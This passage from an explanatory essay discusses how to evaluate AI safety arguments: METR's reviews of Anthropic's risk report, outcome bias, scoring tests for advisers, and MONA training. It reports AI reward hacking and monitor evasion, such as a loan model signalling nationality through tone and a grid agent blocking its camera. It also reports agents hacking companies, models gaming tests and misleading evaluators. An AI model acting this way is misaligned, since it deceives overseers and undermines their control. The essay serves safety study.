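Paul Christiano, who isolated one part of alignment by assuming low stakes, agreed in 2022 that the first critical try has to succeed, but disagreed that researchers can learn little beforehand. If a method relies on reading a model's internal workings, they can test it on models that are not yet dangerous. They can also set up small versions of the feared failure, for instance by giving a model in a closed environment the chance to disable the overseer that grades it, and see what prevents this. Any method might still fail later, but researchers can look for ones that have no particular reason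 to fail just when a system becomes dangerous.

In 1952, Los Alamos successfully exploded a hydrogen device much larger than any fission bomb, so its designers had learned a great deal from experiment before Castle Bravo. But the 1952 device used liquid deuterium as its fuel, so that test could not have shown how the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo's fuel would behave.

Neither side has published a checklist of what would change its mind, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

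| Observation | On Yudkowsky's argument | On Christiano's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A method works on each new generation of models | Weak evidence, since none of these models could have taken over | Good evidence, if the method has no special reason to fail later |
| AI agents misbehave in limited ways and developers correct them | A sign that developers don't understand what they are building | A chance to learn, if they fix the cause and not only the symptom |
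| A test model behaves well until it is strong enough to disable its overseer | The expected pattern, and a fix may only teach models to recognise tests | A strong reason to slow down, and a case on which to try remedies |
| Researchers predict in advance how a model's goals will change as it grows more capable | Stronger evidence than good behaviour | Helpful, but not essential |

The events of 2026 have not settled the matter. In their anniversary post on the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies. The agents did no irreversible harm on the scale Yudkowsky fears, and developers had the chance to respond. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. She adds that it is hard to tell whether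 companies' training makes models safer or only teaches them to do well on the tests, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection.

Good behaviour in current models also doesn't show that later ones will be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

Although Christiano believes in experiments, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and thought the industry was not on track to make that risk acceptably small. Two months later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). If three approaches each had an even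 chance of working and failed independently, all three would fail one time in eight, but approaches developed on the same models are unlikely to fail independently.

Christiano seems to be right that experiments on weaker systems are informative. But they would have to be extremely informative to justify a choice that puts everyone at risk, and neither he nor Yudkowsky currently thinks they are. In practice, they disagree about whether more experiments could be enough and how much time people would need to carry them out.

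### METR's review of a safety argument

Developers already make safety arguments for existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case against catastrophic harm from misaligned models into eight claims. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment did occur.

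Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. The collider review used the same strategy. However, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the direct tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading in the same way. METR (2026), which evaluates the risks of AI models, had already raised this concern in March about an earlier report.

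In October, three METR researchers examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

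In terms of the formula, the reviewers doubted the argument but thought little would happen if it was wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned despite the argument, and a one-in-10,000 chance that a misaligned model of its ability causes a catastrophe. The risk from a flaw is then one in 50,000. If a more capable later model raises the second figure to 5%, the risk rises to 1%, even though the argument for its alignment is just as good. A conclusion that a model is safe because its ability is limited therefore has to be checked again for every stronger model.

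The October review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

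According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't check METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

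## Judging a choice that was made only once

Suppose a city builds a flood barrier that an AI system recommended, with an estimated 5% chance of failure, and a storm breaks through it thirty years later. The estimate may have been wrong, or the city may have been unlucky, since one in twenty such barriers would fail even if the estimate was right. A badly chosen barrier might also stand for a century because no severe storm came.

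### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students saw this case twice, far apart in the list, and gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

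Across seven pairs of cases like this, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings showed the bias too.

Larger studies have found the same thing. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of these people thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who thought it should not gave higher ratings after a success, averaging 1.71 compared with 0.96 after a failure. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the averages were 1.66 and 0.88, although the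 two versions also appear to have stated different risks of death.

The bias also extends to the outcomes of rejected options. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when told it would have paid $300.

It can also lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. Yet when both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let this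 person choose for them and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Someone who knows that a barrier failed, but not what the engineers knew, can reasonably suspect a bad decision.

### How much one result reveals

Suppose one adviser gives a plan a 90% chance of success, another gives it 60%, and the city has no reason to trust either more. After the result, the city updates the odds in favour of the first adviser by multiplying them by the probability the first adviser gave that result and dividing by the probability the second gave it. A success therefore moves the odds from even to 0.9/0.6, or 3 to 2, and a failure moves them to 0.1/0.4, or 1 to 4.

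If the first adviser is right, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

per case. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them takes about thirteen cases. At one flood barrier every fifty years, that would be 650 years.

| Chances given by the two advisers | Odds on the first after a success | Odds on the first after a failure | Cases to reach 20 to 1, if the first is right |
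|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 3 to 2 | 1 to 4 | About 13 |
| 90% and 80% | 9 to 8 | 1 to 2 | About 82 |
| 99.9% and 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | About 30 |

As the last row shows, a single failure can be almost decisive evidence against an adviser who had nearly ruled it out. Likewise, one explosion was enough to show that the designers of Castle Bravo had miscalculated.

A plan's result can be evidence about which adviser made the better forecast without being evidence about whether the plan was the right choice. If the plan is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 50%, and both advisers put the chance higher than that, both would have recommended it.

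### Proposals that nobody tries

Comparing an AI adviser with the officials it advises is harder still, because the city sees only the results of what the officials choose. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a mathematical model of this problem. In every round, a decision-maker picks an option and an adviser names one. The public sees both choices, but only the result of the decision-maker's choice. Either the decision-maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows and more, and the public wants to find out which.

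If both simply name the option they think best, the public may never find out. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe project always yields 2, and a risky one yields 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The risky project is therefore better if its chance of success is above 50%. The table describes two possible worlds, with an official as the decision-maker and an AI system as the adviser.

| Share of rounds | Official picks | AI names | Chance the risky project would succeed, if the AI knows more | The same chance, if the official knows more |
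|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| One third | Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

The public record is the same in both worlds because the risky project goes ahead only in the third row, where it succeeds 80% of the time. When the AI and the official disagree, the AI is right in one world and the official is right in the other, but nobody tries the project, which would show who is right.

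The public can do better if both parties care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko mainly considers "scoring tests", which score each round from the two choices and the observed result, then pick a winner by the average score. If the two parties choose simultaneously, one such test identifies the better-informed party in the long run. With two options, this test adds the value of the result to the official's score when the choices match and subtracts it when they differ. The official therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, while the adviser tries to choose differently.

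Suppose the official and the adviser both know that option A yields 9 and option B yields 1. If the official always picked A, the adviser would always name B, and the official would lose 9 every round. The official's best strategy is to choose randomly, picking A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. If the adviser names A, the official's average score is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Naming B also gives zero, which is enough because the official wins ties.

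An official who knows less than the adviser can't get this mix right. If the official can't tell which option is better and picks each half the time, an adviser who knows A is better will name B, and the official's average falls to −4.

Under this test, when both know the values, the official picks the worse option nine times out of ten, and the public gets an average of 1.8 a round instead of 9. Babichenko proves that with two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the welfare the official could have achieved, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

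If one party sees the other's choice before choosing, no scoring test works in general. One does work when the adviser speaks first, as an AI adviser usually would, and the choice is between a safe option of known value and a risky one. This test leaves out rounds in which the official plays safe. When the official takes the risk, it scores the adviser's recommendation by comparing the result with the safe value. But this gives the official no reason to follow good advice to take a risk, since doing so helps the adviser win. If the official speaks first, no test works even for this kind of choice, because an adviser who knows that playing safe was a mistake can't prove it.

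Other tests can avoid the loss of welfare when the choices are simultaneous. The public could use the matching test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward the official for good results in the rest. By round 10,000, the public would have used the test in only 100 rounds. This design identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

A list of rejected proposals that an AI system says would have gone better proves very little. A city that wants to compare the AI with its officials should ask both, before each decision, to forecast the result of whatever the official chooses, and then score the forecasts. Having the AI and the official take turns deciding would also work, though it is less simple, and the city could let the AI's choice go ahead in some small, reversible matters.

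Even the positive results assume many rounds, with the outcome of each known immediately. Babichenko expects delays to make the comparison harder. For a single barrier, the city has to judge the decision by something other than its outcome.

### Judging the reasoning

When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest analysing it again from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. This is much easier if the adviser wrote down its reasoning beforehand. For a flood barrier, the record should include the options the adviser considered, its forecasts and their sources, how bad it considered a flood to be, and what would have changed its recommendation. A reviewer can then check whether the adviser overlooked an option or a recent sea-level study, whether its forecasts are consistent with one another, and whether the recommendation follows from them.

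An auditor who looks at the reasoning behind buying the £20 million site for a future barrier will ask whether the 20% chance of saving £300 million was a fair estimate. One who looks only at the outcome might call the site a waste if the city never needs it. Buying the site was worthwhile at any chance above about 7%, so the estimate could have been more than double the true chance without making the purchase a mistake.

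Ideally, the reviewer doesn't know the outcome, which is easy to arrange if the review happens before there is one. Otherwise, it may help to ask first what the decision-maker intended. Aiyer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions.

A reviewer who checks the reasoning can't find a mistake that nobody at the time could have recognised. The reviewer can also miss a mistake they share with the adviser, which might happen if both are copies of the same AI model. The city should therefore also score the adviser on many smaller questions of the same type. Advice on a barrier depends on forecasts of tides, repair costs, construction delays and how often the gates will close, and the city can check many of these forecasts within a year.

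If two advisers' forecasts typically differ as much as 90% and 80% do, the city would need about 82 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster. It could easily ask that many in a year, although questions that all depend on the same wet winter would count as fewer. A good record on next year's tides is only indirect evidence of how well an adviser can forecast the 2070s. For these long-range forecasts, the city might also use reciprocal scoring, which compares them with another panel's.

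### Training on approval instead of results

Developers can also train a system on a supervisor's judgment of each step instead of on the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the best-known recent version, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one.

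In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + the supervisor's approval of this step.

The supervisor judges how useful the action will be without waiting to see what happens. The system therefore gains nothing from preparing a later trick unless the preparation looks good to the supervisor.

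Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor programs could pass. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances sceptically. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend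 on nationality.

The third was a simple grid game in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Under ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the researchers' published data that a neural network did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA training.

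The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would later decide the loan, the hidden signals came back. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, because traders might notice the signal and correctly forecast a high score. This is a reason not to base approval of a barrier-advising system's plans on how well they do in a simulator, since the system could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

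MONA also reduces performance, because it blocks good strategies that people can't understand along with bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A supervisor would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The loss in performance is smaller for a decision like the barrier, because developers can't train on a result that is fifty years away, and a city would have little reason to trust a plan that no engineer could follow.

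Heath also replaced the game's perfect supervisor with one that had learned from examples. The best version still produced no hacking, but the program behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect supervisor. This small pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million, so longer training might close much of the gap.

Approval can also lead a system to worse decisions without reward hacking. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that rewarding steps reliably leads to the best final result only if the best action always earns a higher total step reward than any worse action. A score based only on the latest information can fail this condition. For example, a supervisor who has read only the newest survey of a riverbank may see no reason to pay for another, even though an earlier survey found the ground sinking.

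### When reviewers reward what sounds convincing

The main objection to all these methods is that a reviewer may approve whatever sounds convincing. MONA doesn't prevent this, because a persuasive but wrong answer takes only one step.

Good evidence supports the objection. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

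*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward depended on surface features of its answers. The model learned to use more citations and jargon and to avoid definite conclusions. Avoiding conclusions is especially worrying in one-off decisions, because no result can prove a noncommittal adviser wrong.

AI reviewers have similar weaknesses. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge gave its highest rating to the adviser with the worst decisions. That adviser recommended too many interventions, but did so fluently and confidently. The researchers measured decision quality against a reference model rather than real outcomes, so they caution against generalising yet.

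One response is to give reviewers better tools. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" model that answers questions about another model's behaviour. It scored 0.907 on average at telling bad behaviour from good, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It outperformed the other methods on average, and one of its largest gains was in detecting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

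Another proposal is to show reviewers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer, so that answers that merely sound good score lower. Farquhar and colleagues object that this brings back the incentive for an AI to hack its reward over several steps. They prefer to divide the work into steps small enough for a supervisor to evaluate accurately.

Scoring forecasts deals more directly with the noncommittal adviser, because one who answers 50% to everything can't be badly wrong but will score worse than one who knows something. The city can also test its reviewers by giving them arguments with deliberate mistakes. If they approve 95% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones, their approval raises even odds that an argument is sound to only about 1.6 to 1, which is hardly more than the city learned about its two advisers from one success. If they approve only 10% of flawed arguments, their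 approval raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, provided the real mistakes are no harder to spot than the planted ones.
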